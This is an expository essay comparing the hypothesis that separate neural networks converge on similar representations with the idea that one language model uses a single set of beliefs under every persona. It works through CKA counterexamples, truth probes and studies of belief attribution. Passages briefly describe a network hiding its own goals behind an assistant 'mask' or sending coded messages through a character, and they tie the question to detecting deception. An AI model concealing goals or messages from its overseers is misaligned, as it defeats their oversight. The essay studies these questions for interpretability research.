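# Convergence between AI models and the question of a single world model inside one model

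## The two claims and how they came to be confused

Two hypotheses about neural networks are easy to confuse. The convergence hypothesis is that separate networks, trained by different teams on different data, represent things in increasingly similar ways as they grow more capable. The single world model hypothesis is that a single language model draws on one set of beliefs about the world whether it is writing as Aristotle, a tax accountant or a helpful assistant.

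The convergence hypothesis came from comparing image and text networks, and people argue about it mostly with measurements. The idea of a single world model inside one model began as a metaphor, in attempts to say what sort of thing a chatbot is. Whether that idea is true affects how much anyone can learn from a chatbot's statements. If a model still treats a claim as false while one of its characters asserts it, a tool that reads the model's internal state might detect the mismatch. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) connects the question to detecting deception for this reason.

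### Prediction, representation, persona, belief

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. It computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the text so far, called the context. During pre-training, developers run the network over an enormous body of human writing and adjust the weights, step by step, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To produce text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the network again.

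This procedure rewards a good guess at what the writer put next, whether or not it is true. A well-trained model should therefore continue an astronomy textbook with the Earth going round the Sun, and an ancient treatise with the Sun going round the Earth. Guessing well still takes knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue reliably only if it has learned long multiplication. After pre-training, developers adjust the weights again in post-training, using dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate and less harmful. Post-training is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset.

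Between input and output, a network computes long lists of numbers called activations. The network's representation of an input is its activations for that input, treated as a vector (a point in a space of perhaps thousands of dimensions). An observer can learn little from the individual coordinates, because the useful information is in the positions of representations relative to each other. In a good network, for example, "apple" is closer to "orange" than to "carburettor".

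A persona is a character or speaker whose text a language model produces, such as the default assistant. Marks and colleagues illustrate the idea with a short story written by a model that had only been pre-trained. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too, and he writes a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a model has to keep track of what Linda believes, what David knows and what is actually true in the story, and these differ. So a language model certainly carries information about many sets of beliefs. Whether it also has its own set of beliefs underlying these is an open question.

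Here, a world belief is a state in the model that represents a statement about the world as true or false and affects what the model says or infers. This operational definition makes no claim about consciousness. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" in a similar way. They combine the reading of a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to tell true statements from false ones, with tests of whether the model defends a statement when challenged and whether it later reasons from it. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) uses a weaker definition, under which a model believes something to the extent that treating it as a believer helps to explain and predict its behaviour. The paper calls such states "quasi-beliefs", a term borrowed from the philosopher David Chalmers. A model could meet this definition on its answers alone, regardless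 of its internal states, so results under the two definitions can differ without contradicting each other.

The term "world model" is more confusing, because in robotics and related fields it already means a system that predicts the next state of an environment. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built several such systems with different visual components. The capable ones developed geometrically similar internal structures, and the researchers could map features from one system into another with limited loss of performance. It is therefore correct to say that world models converge in this sense of the term, but the result is about separate systems that predict visual scenes and does not involve personas. From here on, "a single world model" means one set of beliefs about the world that a language model uses under every persona.

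### Convergence between models

The best-known statement of convergence is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Huh, Cheung and two colleagues at MIT write that neural networks with different training objectives, data and kinds of input "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". They picture a real world, Z, that gives rise to images, X, and to text, Y. A network trained only on images and one trained only on text are then both learning about Z, so their representations should agree more as each learns more. The name alludes to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know outside objects only by their shadows. In Quanta Magazine's retelling (2026), the networks are the prisoners and the data streams are the shadows.

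The definition behind the metaphor is quite modest. A representation is a function f that assigns a vector f(x) to each input x. From it one can compute a kernel,

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩,

the inner product of the vectors for two inputs, which serves as a measure of how similar the network makes those inputs. Two networks converge, in the sense of Huh and colleagues, when their kernels become more alike. They need not produce the same numbers. If one network's vectors are a rotated copy of another's, every inner product stays the same and the kernels match perfectly, much as two maps of a city agree even if one of them has south at the top. (In practice the team scored agreement mainly by counting how many nearest neighbours two networks assign in common.) As reasons to expect convergence they offer the demands of many tasks at once, the greater capacity of larger networks and a bias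 in training towards simple solutions.

Researchers disagree about how much this shows. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading of the hypothesis, that different networks may arrive at a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations, from a strong reading, that they are recovering the structure of reality itself. It argues that the hypothesis as it stands does not meet the criteria for the strong reading, and that some of the reported agreement may be spurious correlation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examines the hypothesis from what its subtitle calls an Aristotelian view. Huh and colleagues themselves restrict the hypothesis to systems that must do well at many tasks, and allow that a narrow system, such as one that predicts protein structures, might share little with one that steers a car.

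On either reading, the comparison is of how networks arrange inputs. The definition includes nothing about who is speaking, and many of the networks in the original study were vision models, which have no personas.

### One world model behind the characters

The other hypothesis grew out of a puzzle about early chatbots. In a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recounts an argument that the writer known as Janus made in September 2022. Janus argued that a language model such as GPT is a simulator, which works out how a text would continue, rather than an agent with a goal, a servant that follows orders, or an oracle that tries to answer questions correctly. The characters in the text are its simulacra. An anecdote in the essay shows why people found this persuasive. A user asked a model a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it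 and got a good one. The network evidently held the information all along, but the first character it simulated would not have known it.

That anecdote suggests a store of knowledge larger than any one character. Later in the same essay, Alexander describes an enormous world model behind the mask, but there he is talking about people. He speculates that the self is a character that a human brain plays, and that behind it lies a giant predictive model of the universe that takes up nearly the whole brain. He draws a parallel with language models, since he sees both as prediction engines that reward and punishment have moulded into a pleasing character. But he admits that the passage is speculation about human minds, so a reader who cites it as a finding about GPT is extending it by analogy.

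The academic version of the simulator account gives no support to the idea that a model has a single set of beliefs, though people often mention it alongside the picture of a mind behind the mask. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot as a system that role-plays a character. More precisely, they say that at any moment the model maintains a "superposition" of characters, meaning a probability distribution over all those that fit the conversation so far. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. If you ask a chatbot to think of an object, question it and then give up, it will name something that fits its answers. If you ask it to generate that last reply again, it may well name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never settled on one. They also deny that the underlying simulator has beliefs, preferences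 or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions", and that the base model has any true voice.

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic restated and extended these ideas. In their persona selection model, pre-training teaches a network to simulate many different characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They compare the network to an author. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may know better and want the character to be wrong, may believe it too, or may have a purpose outside the story, such as sending readers a coded message. They use this example to classify the odd mistakes of AI assistants, and attribute many of them to the limits of the network, which correspond to the author's own ignorance.

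The comparison is the most natural way into the single world model hypothesis, because human authors have one stock of beliefs and let their characters depart from it on purpose. But Marks and colleagues don't assert that a network has such a stock. They call it potentially fraught to attribute beliefs to the network itself, and sensible to attribute them to the characters. The example also supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because shared ignorance is easy to produce. If a fact is in neither the weights nor the context, no character can state it except by a lucky guess. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup and which names France, the 2018 winner, as champion. Every character that the model plays will lack the later result. It doesn't follow that every character relies on the same judgement of what is true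 when the facts *are* in the weights.

Sturgeon and colleagues turned that last point into a question one can test. A model states that the Earth orbits the Sun and, when it plays Aristotle, states the opposite. Has the role changed only the output, or also what the model internally represents as true? To answer, one has to say what the two personas might have in common, and there are several possibilities:

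- Shared content: the model treats the same statements as true under both personas, whatever the characters say aloud.
- Shared encoding: the model marks truth in the same way in its activations under both, so that one truth probe reads both.
- Shared storage: both personas draw on the same stored information, so that changing it once changes both.

A single world model in the full sense would bring all of these with it. An experiment usually bears on one of them.

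### Rival answers

One answer to the Aristotle question is that the model has one store of knowledge and every character uses it. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit gives the clearest version of this view in *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology* (2024). He describes a chatbot as having reflex-like stock phrases at the surface, a stable character beneath them, and at the bottom a "predictive ground layer", a world model built from texts written from billions of perspectives. The character draws on this layer, which has no values of its own. Lopez-Sola and colleagues similarly describe a persona as a context-dependent subset of a larger worldview. Under this answer, the model stores the Aristotle character's astronomy as a fact about Aristotle, alongside its own belief that the Earth moves.

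One argument for a single shared layer is efficiency. Doctors, novelists and forum users all presuppose that Paris is in France, and a network would waste capacity by storing that fact separately for each kind of speaker. Kulveit says, however, that the three-layer model is a sketch based on long experience with chatbots, and that no tools exist to verify a psychological model of this type. A single layer might also predict billions of perspectives without endorsing any of them, so it would not necessarily give the model a single set of opinions.

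A rival answer divides the network into partly separate sub-models, each with some record of the facts as one kind of character believes them to be. On this view, a model that switches from a physician to a flat-earther also switches, to some extent, to different information. Marks and colleagues suggest something similar with their "persona submodules", parts of a network that contain the logic for simulating characters. But they are discussing agency at that point, and a network could have separate machinery for each personality while all of it used the same stock of facts. Philosophers have reached a related division by asking how many minds a model has. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses a view that counts one mind per persona, so that a single helpful-assistant mind is present on every server that runs the model. One objection is that simultaneous copies of the same persona can hold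 contradictory beliefs. The paper also notes that if training ever made every persona but the assistant inaccessible, this way of counting would leave one mind per model. The number of minds would then depend on training, and the same could be true of beliefs about the world, so that one model might have a single set while another, trained differently, had several.

The remaining answer is an overlapping mixture, in which the network approximates a weighted blend of all the processes that could have written the text so far. The context shifts the weights, the circuits for different speakers overlap heavily, and no component counts as the model's own opinion. This answer is closest to the view of Shanahan and colleagues, although they take no position on whether the network explicitly represents characters. If it is right, we can say what the model believes about the Earth's motion only for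 a given context.

These answers are hard to tell apart when the characters agree. Almost every speaker in the training data agrees about Paris, so a mixture would produce the same agreement between characters as a common store. Telling them apart requires cases where the characters should disagree, such as Aristotle and the assistant on the Sun.

These claims are often mixed up with a related debate about who, if anyone, pursues goals in a chatbot. Marks and colleagues lay out a range of views. At one end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that has its own goals and wears the assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system, which runs the assistant but has no goals. In between, a simple router picks which character to play. These views concern goals, and a network with or without goals of its own could equally well keep one store of facts or several. Evidence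 against the shoggoth therefore doesn't tell us whether the network has a single set of beliefs. *Fictionalism about Personas* (2026) argues that personas are fictional characters that the model generates. It recommends that people who study the insides of networks distinguish the model's properties from those of its characters, which applies to both debates.

### From one reality to one world model

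Someone could easily slip from the claim that AI models converge to the claim that each model contains a single world model. The argument below is a reconstruction, parts of which appear in published work.

1. All networks learn from traces of the same reality.
2. There is one best representation of that reality, and capable networks approach it.
3. So a capable language model contains one world model.
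4. The same network produces all of the model's characters.
5. So one world model, with one set of beliefs, lies under every character.

Gyges defends the first steps of this argument in *On The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, making a much stronger claim than the MIT team. Gyges holds that any system that integrates enough information will approach a single correct way of representing things, because there is one world and therefore "only one true map". Gyges doesn't discuss personas. *There Is Only One AI*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, starts from the same premise but reaches a different conclusion, that competing AI systems will merge into a single distributed one.

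The two claims use the word "one" differently. In the claim that capable networks approach one representation, "one" means "the same kind": each network has its own copy, and the copies are arranged alike. In the claim that a language model contains one world model, "one" is a count of what is inside a single network. Similarly, thousands of libraries use one classification scheme, so a reader who knows the scheme can find the astronomy shelf in any of them. But the scheme doesn't determine whether a particular library's astronomy shelf holds a single textbook that every visitor consults or a dozen that contradict one another.

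A second shift, from representing to believing, makes the first harder to notice. *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, an article from the Swiss technical university EPFL, begins with systems whose representations grow more similar and soon turns to what it would mean if they arrived at "the same internal view of reality". In everyday English, a view of reality includes beliefs about what is true, but a kernel records only which inputs a network treats as similar. Two networks may both place "the Sun orbits the Earth" close to other sentences about astronomy, and their kernels may agree closely, but this doesn't show whether either network treats the sentence as true.

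The original paper added slightly to the confusion. In describing their idealised world, Huh and colleagues remark that knowledge of the probability distribution over its events "would constitute a world model". They mean a statistical description of how likely events are to occur and to occur together. A reader coming from the literature on simulators and masks will probably take "world model" to mean a set of convictions.

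## Why neither claim implies the other

Two models that match perfectly while each holds two sets of beliefs are enough to show that convergence does not imply a single world model. Two models that each hold one set of beliefs but barely match are enough to show that a single world model does not imply convergence. Both examples need only four statements and a precise score for how well two models match, and a reader can check the arithmetic by hand.

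### Measuring a match with linear CKA

A common choice is linear centered kernel alignment, or linear CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks. Feed the same inputs to two networks. Write one network's activations as a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each activation, and the other network's as a table Y. Subtract from every column its own average, so that each column sums to zero. Then

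CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. An equivalent description is easier to picture. For each network, list the inner products between all pairs of inputs, which is the kernel that Huh and colleagues use to define convergence, computed here after centring. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. If each network has only one activation, so that X and Y are single columns a and b, the formula shrinks to (a·b)² / ((a·a)(b·b)), the squared correlation.

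Rotating the activations leaves the kernel unchanged, so it also leaves CKA unchanged. Multiplying every activation by the same number doesn't change CKA either, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, states this rule for any nonzero multiplier, which includes the −1 used below.

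Stretching some directions more than others changes the score, even though the next layer of a network could undo the stretching and produce the same output. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score which ignores all invertible linear changes can't tell representations apart once they have as many independent directions as there are inputs. They also point out that networks trained from different starting points tend to agree on their largest directions, which such a score would ignore.

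### Matching models with two sets of beliefs

Model A can play a medieval astronomer or a modern one. Medieval astronomers knew that the Earth was round, so the two characters agree on two of the following statements and disagree on the other two. A 1 means true and a −1 means false.

| Statement | Medieval astronomer (t) | Modern astronomer (u) |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon orbits the Earth | 1 | 1 |
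| The Sun orbits the Earth | 1 | −1 |
| The Earth orbits the Sun | −1 | 1 |
| The Earth is flat | −1 | −1 |

As vectors, t = (1, 1, −1, −1) and u = (1, −1, 1, −1). Each sums to zero, so centring leaves them unchanged. They are orthogonal, since t·u = 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, and t·t = u·u = 4.

Suppose that model A has two activations. Its mark for a statement is stored in the first, and the second is zero. The mark determines A's outputs and inferences, and A has no other record of what is true. By the operational definition, A then has two sets of world beliefs, and the character it is playing determines which set it uses.

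Model B is a copy of A with its activations rotated by a quarter turn, so its marks appear in the second activation. When both models play the medieval astronomer, X has the columns t and 0, while Y has the columns 0 and t. The only non-zero entry of YᵀX is t·t = 4, so the numerator is 4² = 16. Both norms in the denominator are 4, so CKA = 16 / (4 × 4) = 1. CKA is also 1 when both models play the modern astronomer, but between the two personas inside A, CKA = (t·u)² / (4 × 4) = 0.

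Choosing a different score would not help. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of an input's k closest inputs that two representations have in common. When k = 1, it is also 1 between the models and 0 between the personas. Any score that gives a model a perfect match with its own copy will give A and B one, however many sets of beliefs each model has. The convergence hypothesis describes a trend, but A and B can represent its endpoint because two models can't match better than perfectly.

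### One set of beliefs in models that do not match

The reverse example uses statements that differ in truth, subject and wording.

| Statement | True (t) | About astronomy (u) | No "not" (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon orbits the Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| The Moon does not orbit the Earth | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The vectors t and u are the same as before, though u now records the subject of a statement. The entries of the new vector, v = (1, −1, −1, 1), also sum to zero, and v is orthogonal to both t and u.

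This time model A represents the statements as (t, 3u), whichever persona it plays. Its first activation marks truth, and its second marks the subject three times as strongly. Model B uses (t, 3v) under every persona, so its stronger activation registers whether the sentence contains "not". Both models hold exactly the beliefs t, and a linear probe can read them from the sign of the first activation. Inside each model, CKA between any two personas is 1. Between the models, the arithmetic runs:

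- YᵀX has the entries t·t = 4, 3(t·u) = 0, 3(v·t) = 0 and 9(v·u) = 0, so ‖YᵀX‖² = 16.
- XᵀX has 4 and 36 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ‖XᵀX‖ = √(4² + 36²) = √1312. The same holds for YᵀY.
- CKA = 16 / 1312 = 1/82, or about 0.012.

The nearest neighbours in A and B differ just as much. In A, the statement closest to "The Moon orbits the Earth" is its negation, because both are about astronomy. In B, it is "Paris is in Spain", because neither statement contains "not". The overlap at k = 1 is therefore 0.

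The low score comes from the strength of the activation that has nothing to do with truth. If we replace the 3 with any number c, CKA becomes 1 / (1 + c⁴). It is a half when c is 1 and about one in ten thousand when c is 10, although the models' beliefs are the same throughout. (Four statements are far too few to measure a real network, since, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows, the CKA to expect by chance grows with the number of activations relative to the number of inputs. They are enough for a counterexample.)

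Both claims hold if both models use (t, 3u) under every persona, because the models then match and each has a single world model. Neither claim holds if each model switches beliefs with the persona, and one sorts statements mainly by subject while the other sorts them mainly by wording.

### Content, encoding and storage

In the Moon-and-Paris models, all the personas mark the same statements as true, and they use the same activation to do it. These are separate properties, which the first section called shared content and shared encoding.

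A model could play an assistant and a pirate and give the statements the same labels t under both, but store those labels in its first activation for the assistant and its second for the pirate. A truth probe trained on the assistant would then read only zeros when the model plays the pirate. CKA between the personas would still be 1, because one representation is a rotated copy of the other. In the two-astronomer model, by contrast, a single probe correctly reads what each character treats as true, but the characters disagree.

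A flipped sign is harder to interpret. Suppose the activations are t for the assistant and −t for the pirate, so CKA is again 1. The pirate may have the opposite beliefs in the same encoding, or the same beliefs in a reversed encoding. A researcher can't tell which from the activations for these statements alone, and has to see how the model uses them. If the pirate sails for Spain to reach Paris, its beliefs are reversed. If it sails for France, only its encoding is reversed.

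This is one reason why *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like. The state should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer. It should be coherent, so that rephrasing a sentence does not change whether it is classed as true. It should be uniform, meaning that the same decoding method works across subjects, such as cities and numbers, and the model should use it to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein count a truth direction that flips between subjects as a different code. Shared encoding is the uniformity requirement applied to personas. They also allow that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, without a single belief-like representation. So if a probe fails to carry over from one persona to another, the personas may still agree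 on everything.

Similarity scores can't show whether two personas share a single store of facts. Suppose a model has two complete stores with identical entries, one for the assistant and one for the pirate, and writes what it looks up in either store into the same activations. The two personas then represent every statement identically, so CKA and neighbour overlap are both 1, every probe trained on one persona works on the other, and all their answers agree.

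The duplication shows only when someone changes one of the stores. If a researcher edits the assistant's store so that "The Moon orbits the Earth" becomes false, the assistant's marks change to (−1, 1, −1, −1), while the pirate's stay at (1, 1, −1, −1). After centring, the assistant's marks are (−½, 1½, −½, −½), whose inner product with t is 2, so CKA between the personas falls to 2² / (3 × 4) = 1/3. If there had been one store, the edit would have changed both personas' marks and CKA would have stayed at 1.

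The edit must reach only one store, because an imprecise change that altered the same entry in both would make two stores look like one. Personas that share a store can also disagree. A contrarian persona could look up each entry and take the opposite to be true, so every edit would change what both personas believe but never bring them into agreement.

### Holding a belief and attributing one

Even with a single world model, a network has to keep track of what its characters believe, as in the story of Linda and David. Finding a record of the medieval astronomer's opinion inside the network therefore does not by itself show that the network has a second set of world beliefs, because it may only be attributing that opinion to the astronomer.

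People do this from early childhood. In *A cognitive theory of pretense*, Nichols and Stich propose that the mind keeps what it is pretending in a separate workspace, the "Possible World Box", which can hold the same contents as beliefs. Pretence differs from belief largely in what it affects. *On the relation between pretense and belief* (2003) calls this limit on pretence's effects "quarantining". For example, a child who spills pretend tea does not expect the table to get wet.

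There is good evidence that language models keep a character's belief apart from the facts of a story. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave a small model, Mistral-7B, stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A colleague swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. The researchers trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. Many heads revealed what was really in the pitcher. A smaller group in the middle layers also revealed what Noor thought was in it, with over 80% accuracy. When the researchers pushed activations in a direction that stood for "true for Noor, false in fact", the model's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on stories with a false belief, but fell from 95% to 85% on stories where Noor knew the truth. *Agentic Large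 Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that later work on more models found that the representation of the facts is fairly stable, while that of a character's belief shifts with changes of wording that should not matter.

That leaves open whether the two perspectives use separate machinery. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested this by intervening on models' activations. Their prompts say, for example, that Anna believes a cup is blue and that in reality it is red. They searched for a small set of directions in activation space whose contents, when copied from one prompt into another, would make the model answer with the first prompt's colour. The directions they fitted on questions about Anna's belief also controlled the answers about reality, at 87 to 95% of full strength in three models. The same "slot" therefore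 carries the colour in both cases. A different set of directions, at the end of the question, selects whether the model reports the believed colour or the real one. When the researchers removed the belief selector from one model, its accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to zero.

The study also shows why it matters to change a representation as well as read it. In one model, a linear probe on the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the belief clause or the reality clause, but the slot that drives the answers does not distinguish between them. The probe result alone could have wrongly suggested that the model keeps the two in different places. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), found that directions fitted to one kind of non-actual setting, such as a belief, a fiction, a hypothetical or the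 past, also control the others. Attributing beliefs may therefore be one use of a general ability to record what is true in settings other than the actual world. But the prompt states the colour of Anna's cup, and Anna is someone the text describes. These results do not show that a model speaking *as* Aristotle uses the same stored astronomy as it does when speaking as the assistant.

A character's belief should count as merely attributed only if the model keeps its own verdict and can use it for other purposes. A model playing the astronomer might still use modern astronomy when it narrates an eclipse, or when the user stops the role-play and asks what is true. The two-astronomer model has no such verdict, which is why its beliefs are divided. If we added an activation that held u under both personas and governed everything except the character's lines, the model would have a single world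 model and would still say exactly the same things in character.

A truth probe can easily conflate a character's opinion with the model's own verdict. Suppose the first activation in that modified model holds the character's opinion and the second holds the model's verdict. When the model plays the modern astronomer, both activations hold u. Training a probe in this setting favors neither activation, so the probe may well weight them equally. When the model switches to the medieval astronomer, the activations hold t and u, and the probe outputs their average, (1, 0, 0, −1). The output is zero on exactly the two statements about which the characters disagree. This looks like weak belief, though the model has two definite records that differ.

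For each historical figure, Sturgeon and colleagues compare falsehoods the person would have accepted with falsehoods on similar topics the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. A probe that responded only to present-day truth should treat both groups alike when the model takes on the role. If the accepted falsehoods score higher, the role has affected the probe's output, but that alone doesn't show whether the model now holds Darwin's belief or represents more clearly that Darwin held it.

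### The objection that the examples are artificial

One possible counterexample is enough to refute an implication, so these examples work even though nobody trains a network with two activations. The Moon-and-Paris models also resemble real models more than they seem to. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained network that classifies its inputs by two features, one easy to compute and one hard. The network gets both right on new data, yet the easy feature accounts for over 50% of the variation in its activations just before the output, and the hard one for about 5%. (In the Moon-and-Paris models, truth accounts for 10%.) Similarity scores therefore mostly reflect the easy feature, so a network that computes both features looks very similar to one that computes only the easy one, and very different from one that computes only the hard one.

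Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved more generally, in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, that CKA between two sets of representations can be low even when the same flat boundary separates two classes in both sets with the same margin. This can happen when the second set is a copy of the first with one class moved further away in a suitable direction. If the classes are true and false statements, one truth probe works equally well on both sets despite the low CKA score.

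A better objection is that CKA is the wrong standard of similarity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a stricter one, based on how well the whole input can be reconstructed from each representation. Under that definition, similar representations must also serve equally well for any task that depends only on the input. The Moon-and-Paris example looks weaker by this standard. Both models give each of the four statements its own point, so a decoder that could multiply activations would recover the wording from model A, since v is the product of t and u. We can fix this by using eight statements, in which truth, subject and wording vary independently. CKA is still 1/82, and both models still encode the same truth values, but now no decoder can recover the wording from A or the subject from B.

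Whether two models count as converging depends on the standard used. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks such standards by strength and shows that two models can meet one standard but fail a stronger one. This doesn't affect the two-astronomer example, because the models in it are copies and meet even the strictest standard.

Convergence would still be evidence for a single world model if single world models were more common among networks that match than among networks that don't. A shared cause might produce that pattern. For instance, limited capacity might push networks both towards the same compact representation and towards storing each fact once. Hand-built examples leave out training, so they can't show how common each combination is.

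*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that networks can compute the same function with very different hidden representations. It studies networks with two linear layers, where the output is W₂W₁x. Multiplying W₁ by an invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse changes the hidden representation but not the output. This allowed the researchers to arrange the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant while the network still performed its task perfectly. The same freedom remained when the network had to generalise well or tolerate noise in its inputs. Requiring it to tolerate noise in its weights removed that freedom, and the similarities between its hidden representations then had to reflect the task. Whether a language model ends up with one store of beliefs or several likewise depends on what its training favours.

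## What theory predicts about shared and separate beliefs

Training rewards good predictions without referring to beliefs, personas or the insides of other networks, so any theoretical case for convergence or for a single world model has to be indirect. Theorists first have to work out which internal arrangements would predict well, and then which of those training is likely to reach.

### Three pressures towards similar networks

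Huh and colleagues begin by arguing that each task a network must perform rules out some representations. Any representation good enough for ten tasks is also good enough for any five of them, so adding tasks can shrink the set of suitable representations but never enlarge it. Predicting the next token of arbitrary text involves a huge number of tasks, including arithmetic, translation and geography. Few representations should therefore be suitable for a good language model.

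A small set of solutions can still contain very different ones, because adding tests doesn't rule out any design that can pass them. For example, a network that has to write both as Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer who put the Earth at the centre, and as a modern astronomer could use one store of astronomical knowledge or two. Some tasks need both views at once, such as explaining why Ptolemy's tables predicted eclipses fairly well. A shared store makes these tasks easier, but two stores that can exchange information could also handle them.

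The argument from capacity assumes that a best representation exists. Large networks can express it and so converge on it, while small networks can only learn different approximations. For networks with different training objectives, the argument also requires those objectives to have similar optima, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

Huh and colleagues admit that two large networks could give the same answers on all their training data and still work differently inside. They argue that a bias towards simplicity would make the networks more alike. Developers often penalise large weights, and deep networks seem biased towards simple fits even without a penalty. Huh and colleagues expect this bias to grow stronger as networks get bigger. This argument bears most directly on the single world model, because one store of facts is, other things being equal, simpler than several.

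But different measures of simplicity favour different representations. Braun and colleagues show this for networks with two linear layers. If training finds the solution with the smallest weights overall, the data determine a unique kernel (the table of similarities between inputs). If it finds the solution with the smallest hidden activations and output weights, the kernel is also unique but usually different. In their example, a task in which items belong to a hierarchy, the first kernel mixes the hierarchy with the statistics of the inputs, while the second reflects only the hierarchy. So two teams could both train for simplicity and get networks that compute the same function but have representations that match imperfectly.

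### What an idealised learner recovers

To say where networks are heading, Huh and colleagues work out one idealised case exactly. The world is a sequence of discrete events. A camera or a writer turns each event into an observation, and different events always produce different observations, so no information disappears. A contrastive learner then sees pairs of observations and has to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs that someone picked independently. It scores each pair by the inner product of the two vectors. The best possible score is, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information,

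PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur within the same short window. Suppose that thunder and lightning each appear in 1% of windows. By chance they would appear together in 0.01% of them. If they in fact share 0.5%, the ratio is 50 and the PMI is log 50, or about 3.9. For unrelated events it is zero.

The ideal learner's kernel is the table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) values plus a constant. Each event has one picture and one description, so pictures of two events co-occur as often as descriptions of them. A learner that sees only images and one that reads only text therefore arrive at the same kernel. Huh and colleagues tested this on colours and found that co-occurrence in photographs and in text both gave roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

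They offer this as one candidate for the endpoint and state its assumptions openly. Real observations lose information. For example, a description can't fully convey a total solar eclipse, and a photograph can't express a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that in such cases the information shared by two kinds of data would limit how closely networks agree. The training objective also matters. Shi and colleagues prove, for a simplified contrastive learner, that two contrastive objectives produce different distances between inputs but rank those distances in the same order.

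Critics have also asked what the networks are supposed to be converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on what the "Platonic object" would be. *Reality and Practice*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, responds by reading the mathematics literally. The derivation compares inputs only with each other, and its endpoint is a co-occurrence statistic of the process that generated the data, so it doesn't require Plato's ideal reality. The paper draws instead on Wittgenstein's later philosophy and describes the endpoint as a snapshot of human practice, which keeps changing.

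This relational reading matters for beliefs because people who disagree wrote the training text. Suppose a tenth of the documents come from writers who believe the Sun orbits the Earth and the stars sit on a crystal sphere, and the rest come from writers who believe the Earth orbits the Sun and the stars are distant suns. Each document states each of its writer's two claims independently with probability one half. If each document counts as one window, claims from opposite camps never appear together. The two old claims each appear in 5% of documents and together in 2.5%, which is 10 times the rate expected by chance. The two modern claims each appear in 45% and together in 22.5%, which is only 1.1 times the chance rate.

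Every ideal learner trained on this text would recover the same kernel, so convergence would be perfect. The kernel would contain two camps, with the mistaken one more tightly clustered because it is rarer, but nothing in it would show which camp is right. Huh and colleagues come close to this point when they write that a larger model's biases should reflect those in its data more accurately rather than disappear.

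### One world and many speakers

People who disagree still live in the same world, and a learner can predict them better by taking this into account. Let w stand for a complete list of the facts, which is the same for every document, and let p stand for a speaker, who is new in each document. The probability of a collection of documents x₁, …, xₙ is then

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_w P(w) Πᵢ [ Σ_p P(p) P(xᵢ | w, p) ].

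Inside the brackets, the learner averages over the possible speakers because the writer of document i is unknown. Outside them, it averages over possible worlds because the facts are also unknown, but each possible world applies to all the documents at once. Under the rival arrangement, each kind of speaker has a separate list of facts, and the learner treats the lists as unrelated.

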